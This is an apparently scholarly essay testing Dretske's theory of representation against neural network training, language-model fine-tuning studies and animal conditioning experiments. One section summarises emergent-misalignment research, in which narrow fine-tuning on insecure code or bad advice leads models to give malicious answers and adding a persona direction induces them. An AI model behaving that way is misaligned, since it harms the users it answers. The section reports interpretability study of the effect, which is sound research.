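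If use means control strong enough to improve the output noticeably, indication comes before use in networks with very small starting weights, in Pythia's handling of subject number and in Billa's harder tasks. Indication and use grow together in run 1 and in the induction circuit, and probably in BERT's syntactic attention. Influence on the output comes before indication in run 4, where the feature at first adds only noise. The year states in Pythia are a mixed case, because the starting year is in the input from the beginning and training reverses the effect of the state that carries it.

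The size of the starting weights and the number of outputs a feature serves explain some of this variation. A state that training shaped for one prediction can indicate something useful for a second prediction before it has any effect on that prediction. The state would then already be an indicator before it was used for the second prediction.

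## Does later training recruit features that earlier training built?

Developers usually train a language model in at least two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, producing a base model. A shorter second stage turns the base model into a chatbot or a model that solves hard problems. This stage can use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. However pretraining built the model's features, they already respond to particular things before the second stage begins. If one of them then gains control over a new output, the case looks much more like that of Dretske's rat.

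In a variation on the five runs, earlier training has already made the network's one unit a perfect lamp detector, so h = F, and a second stage adds a new output with a readout weight of zero. The first step changes only the readout weight, whether the new target is F or 0.8F + 0.6N (in the second case, the weight rises to 0.4). If the target is F, later steps strengthen the feature but leave its correlation with the lamp at 1. If the target is 0.8F + 0.6N, later steps mix N into the feature, and its correlation with the lamp eventually falls to 0.8. In both cases, the feature first gains control over the new output because it already indicates the lamp, but it keeps its old tuning only if that tuning suits the new task.

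### Learning from reward

In the five runs, the trainer supplied the right output for every example. Reinforcement learning is closer to conditioning, because the network has to try something before it gets any feedback. Suppose the output is now a score z, and the network presses the lever with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let r be the reward on a trial and r̄ the average reward. The standard rule, called the policy gradient, is

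change in a_j = η × average of [(r − r̄) × h_j × g].

Here g is the rate at which the log-probability of the chosen action rises with z. It equals 1 − p after a press and −p otherwise. The rule follows from how the expected reward changes with a_j. The expected reward is the sum over actions of each action's probability times its reward, and a probability changes at a rate equal to itself times the rate of change of its logarithm. Subtracting r̄ doesn't change the average update, but it reduces the noise.

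Let h be +1 when the lamp is lit and −1 when it is dark. The readout weight is zero, so the network presses half the time, and the four kinds of trial (lit or dark, press or no press) are equally common. Only a press in the light brings food, worth 1, so the average reward is 0.25.

| Trial | r − r̄ | h | g | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit, press | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lit, no press | −0.25 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
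| Dark, press | −0.25 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Dark, no press | −0.25 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.125 |

The products average 0.125, so the lamp detector gains control over the lever. A detector for a tone that sounds at random gains nothing on average. If the food depended on the tone instead, the tone detector would gain control and the lamp detector would gain nothing on average. Lockery and Stich describe this kind of selection.

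The rule does not always pick out indicators, though. A unit whose value is always 1 also gains 0.125 here, because pressing brings more reward on average than doing nothing, and pressing in the dark carries no penalty. If each press in the dark carried a penalty equal to the reward from the food, the constant unit would gain nothing and the lamp detector would gain 0.25.

As with the rat, the action has to happen before reward can strengthen it, so a network that almost never presses learns almost nothing. But the policy gradient also changes the incoming weights. The product (r − r̄) × g replaces the residual error in the earlier formula, and a_j still multiplies it. Reinforcement learning can therefore reshape any feature that the output uses, and experiments are needed to find out whether it mostly recruits existing features.

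In language models, one reward often covers an answer thousands of words long, so every feature active while the model writes it shares in the credit. Only averaging over many answers separates the useful features from the rest.

### A direction that gained a new effect

Models trained to reason write out their working and often backtrack, meaning that they stop to reconsider, typically with the word "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origins of backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The model's developers made it by supervised fine-tuning of the base model Llama-3.1-8B on a stronger model's written reasoning.

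Ward and colleagues collected the reasoning model's answers to 300 prompts and had another model mark where backtracking occurred. They averaged the reasoning model's internal activity about 8 to 13 tokens before those points and subtracted its average over the full answers. They repeated this for the base model on the same text. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean identical directions.

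Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activity at layer 10 made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. Adding random noise also caused some backtracking, but less. Neither the base model's direction nor the reasoning model's made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction did not directly raise the score of words like "wait", so it probably stands for something more abstract.

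This is the closest match to recruitment in the evidence on language models, since a direction that had no effect on backtracking acquired one. It is less clear what the direction indicates, because it is active throughout much of the text and did not correlate cleanly with backtracking when Ward and colleagues used it as a probe. They studied one model and describe the result as an existence proof. Their test also rules out only an effect on backtracking in the base model, where the direction may have influenced other predictions.

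### What the base model can already do

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a direction to make the base model produce it. The base model then generated the answers, and where the two models' next-token predictions differed, the reasoning model's activity determined which direction to add.

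For four models trained by reinforcement learning, applying the directions to the base models recovered about 76 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the base and reasoning models, on average over three sets of mathematics problems. For four models trained by imitation, it recovered 11 per cent. The fairest comparison is between a reinforcement-trained model and an imitation-trained model that share the same 32-billion-weight base model. On school mathematics problems, the base model's accuracy rose from about 69 to 95.5 per cent with the directions for the reinforcement-trained model, which itself scored 97.2 per cent. It rose to only 78.4 per cent with the directions for the imitation-trained model, which itself scored 97.6 per cent. Random directions made the base model worse.

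Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation installs new ones. They allow that their method may be worse at finding the directions for imitation-trained models. In Dretske's terms, their result mostly concerns M, the behavior. It shows that the base model could already produce the reasoning steps, much as an untrained rat can already push a lever. It doesn't show that the base model had a state C indicating when to check a result, because the reasoning model supplied that information.

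The nine pairs include the one that Ward and colleagues studied, where the method recovered none of the reasoning model's advantage. The base model scored 45.6 per cent on the school problems by itself and 44.0 with the added directions, while the reasoning model scored 94.3. This can be reconciled with the backtracking result if the fine-tuning kept an old direction and built much of the machinery that responds to it. That would explain why the direction had no effect on backtracking in the base model.

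### Persona features

More evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned models on insecure code and the models began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched GPT-4o for features involved in such misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity on pretraining text. This tool breaks a network's activity down into a large set of features. Of its 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested each by adding its direction to the original model's activity. In pretraining text, the feature with the strongest effect responds to speech by morally questionable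 characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

The feature must have existed before the fine-tuning, but the search could hardly have traced the change to anything else. An autoencoder trained on earlier activity can describe later changes only using features it has already learned, so it would miss a completely new one.

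A more demanding test is to remove the old structure and see whether training still has its effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf had the model read the same answers after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded the difference in its activity. Because the answers were identical, the resulting directions indicate how the prompt described the speaker. Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding Nadaf's directions to the model without any fine-tuning produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers.

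Removing the existing structure comes close to testing the dependence reading, because it shows what training does without that structure. But the removal also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour that the examples taught directly. It may have stopped the model from learning the task at all, which would make the absence of general misalignment less surprising.

Both experiments also show that persona features fit recruitment poorly in one respect. Adding the feature to the original model produced malicious answers, so the path from C to M existed before fine-tuning, at least when the feature was strongly activated. The main change Wang and colleagues measured was that the feature became more active on the same questions. Fine-tuning therefore changed the conditions that activate the feature, while its effect was largely in place, whereas in Dretske's account C responds to the same conditions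 as before and its effect changes. Fine-tuning may have recruited some earlier feature to activate the persona, but neither experiment identifies one.

### Counting new and old features

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, as in the studies of Pythia's checkpoints. This comparison can help show how many of a model's features are new after the second stage of training. With an older type of crosscoder, they found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but about two-thirds of these were also present in the base model. The older crosscoder's training method had pushed their directions in the base model to zero, or had split one shared feature into two.

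An improved crosscoder found 134 features specific to the chat model and 62,373 that the two models shared. The new features included ones for harmful requests, for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own experiences. About 40 per cent of the new features were active mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. When Minder and colleagues used the same method to compare a reasoning model with a version that had undergone further reinforcement learning, they found no new features.

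These numbers suggest that later training adds few features, but they do not show that it leaves the old ones unchanged. More than 11,000 features fell into none of the clear categories. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that crosscoders can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different things, which was also a limit with Pythia.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a more controlled comparison by training the same base models on the same data, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning. Imitation quickly produced many features specific to the new model and displaced some old ones. Reinforcement learning produced few new features and mostly changed the strength of those shared with the base model. Strengthening 16 of these shared features in the base model Qwen2.5-7B corrected its answers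 to 56 per cent of the science questions it had previously got wrong in one test. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the score on those questions could only rise, and almost any disturbance might correct a few answers.

*RL's Razor* (2025) provides similar evidence. It compared trained models with their base models on a scale where 1 means that both treat the same passages as similar. Models scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning but 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

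*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that reinforcement learning can be lazy. It measured how far each trained model's next-word probabilities diverged from those of its lazy approximation, in which every weight keeps its starting effect. The divergence (0 means no difference) ranged from 0.04 to 0.125 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and was 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained by imitation. The imitation-trained models may have moved further from where they started, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Lazy training can also change more than the readout, as the lazy version of run 1 showed.

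### When fine-tuning reshapes features

Fine-tuning can damage features learned in pretraining. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, gave pretrained image networks a new final layer, then trained either that layer alone or the whole network. Over ten tests, the fully trained networks averaged 85 per cent accuracy on images like those used in training, compared with 83 per cent for networks with only the new layer trained. On images of a different kind, the fully trained networks averaged 59 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others.

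Their explanation relies on the same coupling as in the five runs. The final layer's weights start out random, and their errors change the features while training corrects them. In the linear networks that Kumar and colleagues analyse, the features change only along directions in which the training examples vary. Features for other images change less, so the new final layer no longer suits them.

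Training the final layer first and the whole network afterwards changed the features 10 to 100 times less, and gave better accuracy on both kinds of image. Once the final layer reads the features well, little error remains to change them. How much fine-tuning recruits existing features therefore depends partly on how the engineer chooses to train the network. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) varies how long the final layer trains alone. It finds that skipping this step can change the features so much that they become worse, but that changing them too little leaves different classes of input hard to tell apart.

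*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, fine-tuning can build a missing feature while leaving the pretrained ones intact. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on how many useful features the network already has. Training from a random start may fail to form the same feature. A network can therefore recruit old features and build a new one in the same stage of training.

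Reinforcement learning probably also builds some features if it continues long enough on hard problems. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it rarely solved. Over 2,048 steps, the model steadily improved on problems that the starting model had never solved, and the lazy approximation began to fail. The model also lost the ability to solve some easy problems.

But new answers don't prove that a model has new features. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that when a trained model does something new, it is usually unclear whether the base model lacked the behaviour, rarely produced it, or had encountered it in pretraining. To avoid this uncertainty, the study trains a small transformer from scratch on known material before reinforcement learning.

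### A first job or a change of job?

Pretraining kept a feature because it helped to predict text, so the feature has usually been in use before later training begins. The feature for disreputable characters, for example, presumably helped GPT-4o to predict what such characters would say next. If that earlier use gave the feature the function of indicating something, the feature was already a representation, and later training only gives it a new use.

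Dretske's account seems to allow later training to recruit features that earlier training built. If someone took the thermostat from a furnace and connected it to a garage door, its metal strip would still indicate the temperature. The first job would have given the strip that function, and the second would use it for something else. The rat's light detector probably had some earlier use as well.

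Whether pretraining gave a feature its first function depends on how we read Dretske's condition. On the selectivity and dependence readings, it could have done so if the feature gained its influence over predictions because of what it indicated, even if training was still tuning the feature at the time. Fine-tuning would then change the feature's existing function. On the prior-indication reading, a feature that had any influence on those predictions before it was tuned got no function from them. Its first function would come from a later stage of training that gave it a new output to control. The order of events in fine-tuning would then satisfy Dretske's condition, but we would have to say that many features of a base model represent nothing, however well they help it predict text, until the model is trained to use them for something else.

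## Does animal learning recruit indicators or build them?

On the prior-indication reading, many features of a base model would have no content. Dretske could accept that result if animals, the learners he designed his theory for, usually start with the indicators they need. Some conditioning works that way, but in experiments on monkeys and mice, learning also changed what brain cells responded to.

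### Touch and shock in a sea slug

Lockery and Stich tested Dretske's account on *Aplysia*, a sea slug with a simple nervous system. In 1989, neuroscientists knew little about how operant conditioning works at the level of cells, so Lockery and Stich used classical conditioning, the kind Pavlov studied in dogs.

When something touches the slug's siphon, a fleshy spout, the slug pulls its gill into a cavity on its back. More than 20 sensory neurons each respond to touch on a particular region of the siphon and connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. A shock to the tail causes a much stronger withdrawal, so it can serve as the reinforcer. In experiments published in 1983, researchers paired the activity of one siphon neuron with tail shocks. The gill response to that neuron grew, but the response to another siphon neuron, which they had not paired with shocks, did not.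 Physiologists later traced the change to the synapse between the sensory and motor neurons.

Here C is the firing of a sensory neuron, F is touch on its patch of skin and M is gill withdrawal. C indicated F before training, and training strengthened C's existing link to M.

*The molecular biology of memory*, a review, describes the controls that support this interpretation. Slugs touched just before each shock developed a stronger reflex than slugs that received unpaired touches and shocks, touches alone or shocks alone. The comparison with shocks alone matters because shocks can make a slug more reactive in general, whatever its sensory neurons indicate. When experimenters touched both the siphon and the mantle shelf, another part of the body, but paired touches at only one site with shocks, only the reflex to touch at that site grew.

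The review also explains how the pairing works. When a sensory neuron fires, calcium flows into it and makes an enzyme that produces the messenger molecule cAMP more active. If the neuron fires just before the shock, it later releases more transmitter than an unpaired neuron does. The shock corresponds roughly to the residual error in the readout formula, and the neuron's recent firing corresponds to the feature's value, since the connection grows most when the two coincide. Nothing in this mechanism corresponds to the formula for the incoming weights, which would change the kind of touch that makes the neuron fire.

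Later research has revised this account in two ways. First, the synapse changes on the motor neuron's side as well as the sensory neuron's. This makes no difference to Lockery and Stich, who argue that the physical details of the connection don't matter. The second revision is more serious because it concerns what the sensory neuron indicates. *Network processes involved in the mediation of short-term habituation in Aplysia* describes two parallel pathways from the siphon, one made up of the well-studied LE neurons and the other of ULT neurons, which respond to weaker touches. A firm touch probably activates both, so a conditioned slug may have more than one candidate for C. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* describes *Aplysia* neurons that respond best to sharp pokes and pinches and ignore light brushing. If the siphon neurons in the conditioning experiments are of this kind,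 they indicate potentially harmful pressure rather than touch in general. In either case, the indicator exists before training.

### Retuning and reweighting

The slug's sensory neurons connect directly to its motor neurons. In a monkey's brain, many more cells lie between the eye and the hand, and learning could change any of them. Researchers have studied this in perceptual learning, the improvement in seeing or hearing that comes with practice. *Asymmetric stimulus representations bias visual perceptual learning* describes two hypotheses about what changes. On the retuning hypothesis, practice changes what sensory neurons respond to. On the reweighting hypothesis, it changes how much each sensory neuron contributes to the decision. These two changes correspond to the two update formulas for a network, although gradient descent applies both at every step.

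In a common test, a monkey judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Neurons in a visual area called MT respond to the direction of motion. According to Baker and colleagues, interventions on MT influence the monkey's decisions in such tasks, so the brain uses these indicators. Law and Gold trained macaques to discriminate directions of motion and recorded from MT and from LIP, a later region involved in decisions. According to the summary of their 2008 results in *Increase in MST activity correlates with visual motion learning*, training changed the responses of neurons in LIP but not in MT. One interpretation is that the monkeys learned to make better use of direction detectors that stayed the same.

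This looks like recruitment, or at least an extension of an existing use, though the neurons in LIP also changed what they responded to. If they changed because their inputs from MT were reweighted, the same change altered how MT was read out and how LIP was tuned. The same is true in a network with several layers, where each weight is an outgoing weight for one unit and an incoming weight for the next. Whether learning recruited an indicator or built one then depends on which cell we call C.

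Monkeys that learn to sort directions of motion into categories provide a clearer case of building. *Choice-correlated activity fluctuations underlie learning of neuronal category representation* analysed 67 MT neurons and 156 LIP neurons from monkeys trained this way. In MT, 91.0 per cent of the neurons responded purely to direction. In LIP, 69.9 per cent did, and another 18.0 per cent responded to a mixture of direction and category. Even among the direction-tuned LIP neurons, the preferred directions formed two clusters (P = 0.003). Clustering in MT was not significant (P = 0.08), though the smaller sample would have made it harder to detect.

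Even before training, an LIP neuron that prefers a direction well inside one category correlates with that category, much as the feature in run 1 correlated weakly with the lamp. Training could then have turned these LIP neurons from poor indicators of the category into better ones.

Other experiments found changes in areas that mainly process vision. Adab, Popivanov and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptual learning of simple stimuli modifies stimulus representations*, recall an earlier finding that practice at judging the orientation of noisy striped patterns made single neurons in visual area V4 better at distinguishing those patterns. They also report changes in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area. *Increase in MST activity* found that motion learning in people was accompanied by greater activity in MST, a motion area close to MT, but by no change in areas analogous to LIP.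 This is nearly the reverse of Law and Gold's result, but the human study used brain scans, which pool the activity of many neurons and can't show directly how each one is tuned.

*Perceptual Learning of Motion Direction Discrimination with Suppressed and Unsuppressed MT* concludes that practice may change early visual areas, decision areas or both, depending on the task and the training. It adds that in several animal studies the changes in early visual areas were too small to explain all of the improvement in behaviour. So reweighting probably accounts for much of perceptual learning, but retuning also occurs.

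### Old patterns and new ones

In most experiments, researchers don't know exactly how the activity they record affects behaviour. With a brain-computer interface they do, because they choose the readout themselves. In one series of 48 experiments, three rhesus macaques moved a cursor towards targets using activity in the motor cortex. A computer reduced the activity of the recorded neurons to ten numbers and used a formula to convert those into the cursor's velocity. Once a monkey controlled the cursor well, the experimenters changed the formula. Performance dropped abruptly, then recovered over several hundred trials, within a session of one to two hours.

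The experimenters compared the last 50 trials before the switch with the 50 best trials after it. The monkeys kept almost the same overall set of activity patterns but used them for different movements, and they remained slower than before the switch. The most effective strategy would have been to produce new patterns that moved the cursor quickly under the new formula. The amount of change in the set differed greatly from what that strategy would produce (P < 10⁻¹⁰), but not significantly from what pure reuse would produce (P = 0.55). Sessions with more learning did tend to show more variation along the dimensions that the new formula used, which is a slight sign of new patterns.

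Reuse of this sort isn't quite recruitment. Suppose a pattern used to occur when the monkey wanted to move the cursor left, and now occurs when it wants to move right. The pattern is old, but it indicates a different target. The computer fixed the pattern's effect on the cursor, and learning changed what causes the pattern. Something similar happened in the variation of run 1 where the unit began to turn into a detector of darkness. But we could instead take C to be an earlier state that indicates where the target is, and M to be the motor cortex pattern. On that reading, learning connected an existing indicator to an existing output, as it does in Dretske's rat.

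The ten numbers cover only the patterns that the neurons normally produce together. In earlier experiments, monkeys did not readily learn formulas that required patterns outside this range in a single session. They can learn them over several days if the training moves gradually toward the new formula. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* offers an explanation from a simulated network. If the new readout has nothing in common with the network's usual activity, the network can't learn the feedback connections it needs to correct that activity. The simulation added three intermediate readouts, each overlapping with activity the network could already produce, so that the network could learn useful feedback at every step. Run 5 got stuck in a similar way, with neither use nor correlation to build on.

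Baker and colleagues suggest that monkeys find established patterns easier to use because those patterns already have effects elsewhere in the brain. If so, earlier use influences which states learning can recruit for a new use. This also fits what happens when developers fine-tune a pretrained network.

New learning can also alter the states that support old skills. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, found that monkeys used different neural activity for a familiar cursor task after learning a new one. The altered activity still suited the new task and did not impair performance on the familiar one.

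Individual neurons can change their responses even when the task stays the same. *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (2017) followed neurons for a month while mice performed a navigation task they had already learned. The relation between each neuron's activity and the task was mostly stable within a day but changed greatly over weeks, although the population carried stable information for more than a week. This is awkward for Dretske if C is a single neuron, because the neurons that gained control during training may no longer carry the information a month later. Treating C as a pattern across many neurons makes this less awkward, but researchers would still have to show that the same pattern persists.

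### If building rules out content

The prior-indication reading probably has to cover only the control that training adds if it is to include the slug's touch neurons. Even then, it is unclear whether a monkey's category neurons, or the motor patterns the monkey took days to acquire, qualify as representations. Yet neuroscientists treat states like these as standard examples of representations, and Dretske meant his theory to cover what animals learn. If an indicator built during learning can't have content, the theory excludes much of what it was meant to explain, as well as neural networks.

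The experiments don't fully establish this conclusion, because most compare the brain before and after training, and they rarely show whether a neuron was influencing behaviour while its tuning changed. Someone who favours the prior-indication reading could suppose that the brain first built the category neurons and only later connected them to the monkey's choices. The V4 neurons fit that reading more easily, since they may already have distinguished the patterns to some extent before practice improved them.

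The two-stage story is harder to believe for the categories. If the boundary between them is arbitrary, the monkey can discover it only from the rewards that follow its choices, so the tuning of the category neurons must depend on feedback about behaviour. This doesn't prove that the category neurons had any control over behaviour while they were changing, because other neurons could have produced the choices at first. But the study of category learning simulated a process in which a neuron's tuning changes because its fluctuations correlate with the animal's choices, and the simulation correctly predicted clustering in LIP but not in MT. This result makes it less likely that the category neurons were fully built before they were used.

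Adult animals also bring the results of earlier learning to any new task. *Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history* compared LIP activity in monkeys that performed the same tasks after different long-term training, and found that the activity reflected their training. An indicator that exists before a task may therefore be one the animal built for an earlier task.

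### Are a few basic cases enough?

Dretske could reply that he needs recruitment only in some basic cases. The slug's touch neurons and the monkey's direction detectors indicate things before a given piece of learning starts, and learning gives them new influence because of what they indicate. These cases would be enough to show that meaning can help explain behaviour. More complicated states could get their content in another way, perhaps by combining simpler states.

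The reply works if Dretske aims only to show that meaning can sometimes affect what an animal does, but it fits less well with his larger ambitions. Lockery and Stich report that the only major difference Dretske saw between what a sea slug acquires in conditioning and his own belief that there is beer in the fridge was that people have many more such states, in much richer networks. If the beer belief depends on states that learning built, an account limited to ready-made indicators does not cover it.

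The reply also needs to explain how the built states get their content. Combining signals from neurons that represent single directions isn't enough to make a category neuron represent a set of directions. A neuron with random connections would also combine such signals, and nobody would say that it represents the mixture. The obvious difference is that learning shaped and kept the category neuron's connections because the combination indicated the category. This is Dretske's own explanation of content, applied to an indicator that did not exist beforehand. Either the explanation works here and content doesn't require a ready-made indicator, or the category neuron still represents nothing and appealing to the basic cases doesn't help.

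A narrow scope would trouble Lockery and Stich less. They think animals and people may have quite different kinds of representation, and that Dretske's kind could help explain what animals do even if it is a poor model of human belief. On that view, the theory could apply to the slug but not to the monkey's category neurons, which would need another account.

If the requirement applied only to basic cases, neural networks could meet it too, since a network recruits existing features when later training adds a new output whose readout weights start at zero. If a few such cases are enough to support the content of everything an animal later builds, it is hard to see why they wouldn't be enough for a network.

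## Does shaping a feature and its use together break the "because it indicates" condition?

Gradient descent builds many of a network's features while they are already affecting an output. Dretske's condition requires C to come to cause M because C indicates F. If C indicates F partly because it affects M, the explanation seems to be the reverse of the one the condition requires.

### The case for a break

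Run 4 is the plainest example. The unit's weight on the lamp, w1, starts at zero, so the unit is not sensitive to the lamp at first. It begins to indicate the lamp only because it already affects the output. This reverses the order in Dretske's rat, where the light detector gets its job because of what it detects.

Run 4 had only one unit, so perhaps that unit was bound to become the lamp detector. Adding a second unit makes the difficulty worse. Suppose a network has two linear units, and each also responds, with a weight of 0.6, to its own noise source, which is independent of the other source and of the lamp. The network multiplies each unit's value by its readout weight and adds the results. Training again uses F as the target and a step size of 0.5. The table tracks two such networks.

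| Network and unit | Readout weight at start | Correlation with F at start | Readout weight after four steps | Correlation after four steps | Readout weight at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unit 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| A, unit 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0 |
| B, unit 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| B, unit 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0 |

In network A, the units start with equal readout weights, but only unit 1 correlates with the lamp. Unit 1 comes to control the output, while unit 2's readout weight rises to about 0.2 and then fades away, as Dretske's theory would lead us to expect. In network B, neither unit indicates the lamp at the start, but unit 1 has three times the readout weight of unit 2. The first training step therefore raises unit 1's lamp weight three times as much as unit 2's, and unit 1 comes to control the output, as in network A. If we swapped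 the two starting readout weights, unit 2 would become the lamp detector. In network B, then, unit 1 rather than unit 2 controls the output because a random draw gave it more control at the start.

After four steps, the two networks are nearly the same. Someone who studied them only from then on would be unlikely to discover that indication determined the outcome in one and prior influence in the other.

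The old timing problem also arises here. In run 4, the unit's correlation with the lamp is 0.08 after the first step and reaches 0.82 only on the eighth. By then the readout weight is already 0.58, about two-thirds of its final value. If we explain that weight by saying that the unit is an accurate lamp detector, we cite a fact that became true after most of the weight's growth had happened.

### The step-by-step reply

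The update formulas that create the difficulty also suggest an answer. We can write the change in run 4's readout weight as

change in a = 0.5 × [w1(1 − a·w1) − a·w2²].

The second term, which comes from the noise, can only reduce a positive readout weight. The first term contains w1. So the readout weight can grow on a step only if the unit correlates with the lamp when that step begins.

On the first step of run 4, w1 is zero and the readout weight falls. On the second, w1 is 0.05, so the first term adds 0.025 and the noise subtracts 0.015. The readout weight rises, which makes the lamp weight grow faster on the third step, and so on. The explanation never needs a fact that doesn't hold yet. Each increase in control depends on how well the unit indicates the lamp at that time, not on its eventual accuracy.

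The unit in run 4 first gained influence by chance, but run 5 shows that this influence would not have lasted without later tuning.

The circle would be vicious if the unit had to indicate the lamp before it could have any influence, and had to have influence before it could indicate the lamp. Neither could then begin, and run 5 ends in this position. But a small amount of either is enough to start the process, and each then increases the other. Biologists give this kind of explanation when they say that some moths have long tongues because they feed on deep flowers, and that the flowers are deep because the moths have long tongues. Each generation of moths responds to the flowers of its own time, so the moths' influence on the flowers doesn't prevent the flowers from explaining anything about the moths. Run 4 seems to me to be an ordinary causal loop of the same sort.

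A drawback of the reply is that it uses the weaker notion of indication. A feature with a correlation of 0.08 is a very poor sign of anything, yet the reply relies on that correlation as its explanation on the second step. The problem is less serious in networks where features become accurate well before they noticeably help the output, as experiments found with subject number in Pythia.

Shaping a feature through its effects may even help with an objection to Dretske's original account. Ludwig points out that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may insult you back, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Learning would therefore have to recruit C for a role that varies with the learner's other states. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could do this, since it links one state to one movement. Backpropagation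 takes the later layers into account, so it can tune a unit whose effects depend on other units. Ludwig also asks how a process that responds only to nearby stimuli could give a state a role suited to a distant condition. Gradient descent doesn't solve this problem, because its corrections depend only on the inputs and targets it receives.

### Does the learning step assume what it should explain?

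Philosophers accused Dretske of circularity long before anyone applied his theory to language models. Richardson accepts one such charge, made by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, and tries to repair the theory with the idea of a "standby function". Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, makes a more recent charge about how representation first appears in any physical system. Wu argues that Dretske's account runs into difficulty exactly where learning enters, because a system must already have the right causal and functional organisation to acquire the function of responding to an indicator, and Dretske doesn't explain where that organisation came from.

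Wu accepts that every theory leaves something unexplained, but defines a presupposition as vicious only when the conditions a theory takes for granted are already part of what it is meant to explain. An account of how representation begins would have a vicious presupposition if it started from a system already organised to use representations.

By that standard, run 4 needs only a unit, a connection from the unit to the output, an error and a rule for changing the weights. The connection starts with a random weight, so the unit affects the output from the start, before there is any content for the output to use. This looks like an ordinary dependence on prior conditions. Construction seems to require slightly less than recruitment, since the rat needs a working light detector before its training starts.

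The error is a more serious problem. In the five runs, the trainer computes it from the right answer, so somebody or something has to register whether the lamp is lit. If the unit's function comes from the trainer's knowledge, it comes from outside the unit, as the thermostat's function came from the engineer. Pretraining on text is less clear-cut. Nobody needs to label the next word, because it is already in the text, but people who knew about the world wrote that text.

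Wu would probably not regard any of this as enough. Wu wants an explanation of the origin of states that are directed at some target, whose content later processing is sensitive to, and that can be wrong in a way that counts as failure by the system's own organisation, not merely by an observer's judgement. Wu grants that learning needs no earlier representations to produce "statistical encodings", which are states that compress regularities in data. But Wu thinks existing theories cannot settle whether these encodings are also representations in this fuller sense.

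The third mark is hard for the lamp detector to meet, because nothing in the network registers a false alarm once training stops. But a ready-made detector that training had merely connected to the output would have the same problem. Wu's argument therefore bears on whether either kind of learning is enough for representation, and gives no special reason to distrust learning that changes a feature and its use together.

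### Which fact does the explaining?

The philosophers Frank Hofmann and Peter Schulte argued in 2014 that Dretske had picked out the wrong structuring causes. They first objected that treating meanings as structuring causes forces him to divide meanings far more finely than seems plausible. They then argued that even these finely divided meanings can't be the explanation, because the facts about what C indicated, which partly make up its meaning, are better candidates. Finally, they argued that the real structuring cause is only that C and F occurred together, not that C indicated F.

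The readout formula gives their last step some support, because the result is the same whether or not a law connects the feature to the lamp. Suppose that in 20 photographs, by coincidence, the rat faces left whenever the lamp is lit and right whenever it is not. A unit that detects which way the rat is facing would gain control over the output exactly as a lamp detector with the same values would. By Dretske's definition, the unit would not indicate the lamp, because the rat could easily have faced the other way.

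Dretske could answer that the law explains the co-occurrence. If the rat's direction and the lamp were independent, and each were equally likely to take either of its two values, the chance of a perfect match in 20 photographs would be about one in a million. That chance shrinks with every added photograph, so a consistent match in a large and varied training set nearly always results from some real dependence. I think this keeps indication as an indirect part of the explanation, but it doesn't make the finished meaning an additional cause.

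Ludwig has a related complaint that C's function comes too late to explain why C causes M. Gradual training may help Dretske with the timing, because if run 4's unit acquires the function of indicating the lamp on, say, the fifth step, it has that function before most of its readout weight develops. But Ludwig also has an argument that doesn't depend on timing. He replaces "C represents F" with Dretske's own definition of it, so that "C causes M because C represents F" becomes, roughly, "C causes M because C causes some movement because it indicated F". The part that is meant to explain why C causes M now contains a report that C causes something, along with the reason why. The earlier indication is what explains why C causes M, however slowly the function develops.

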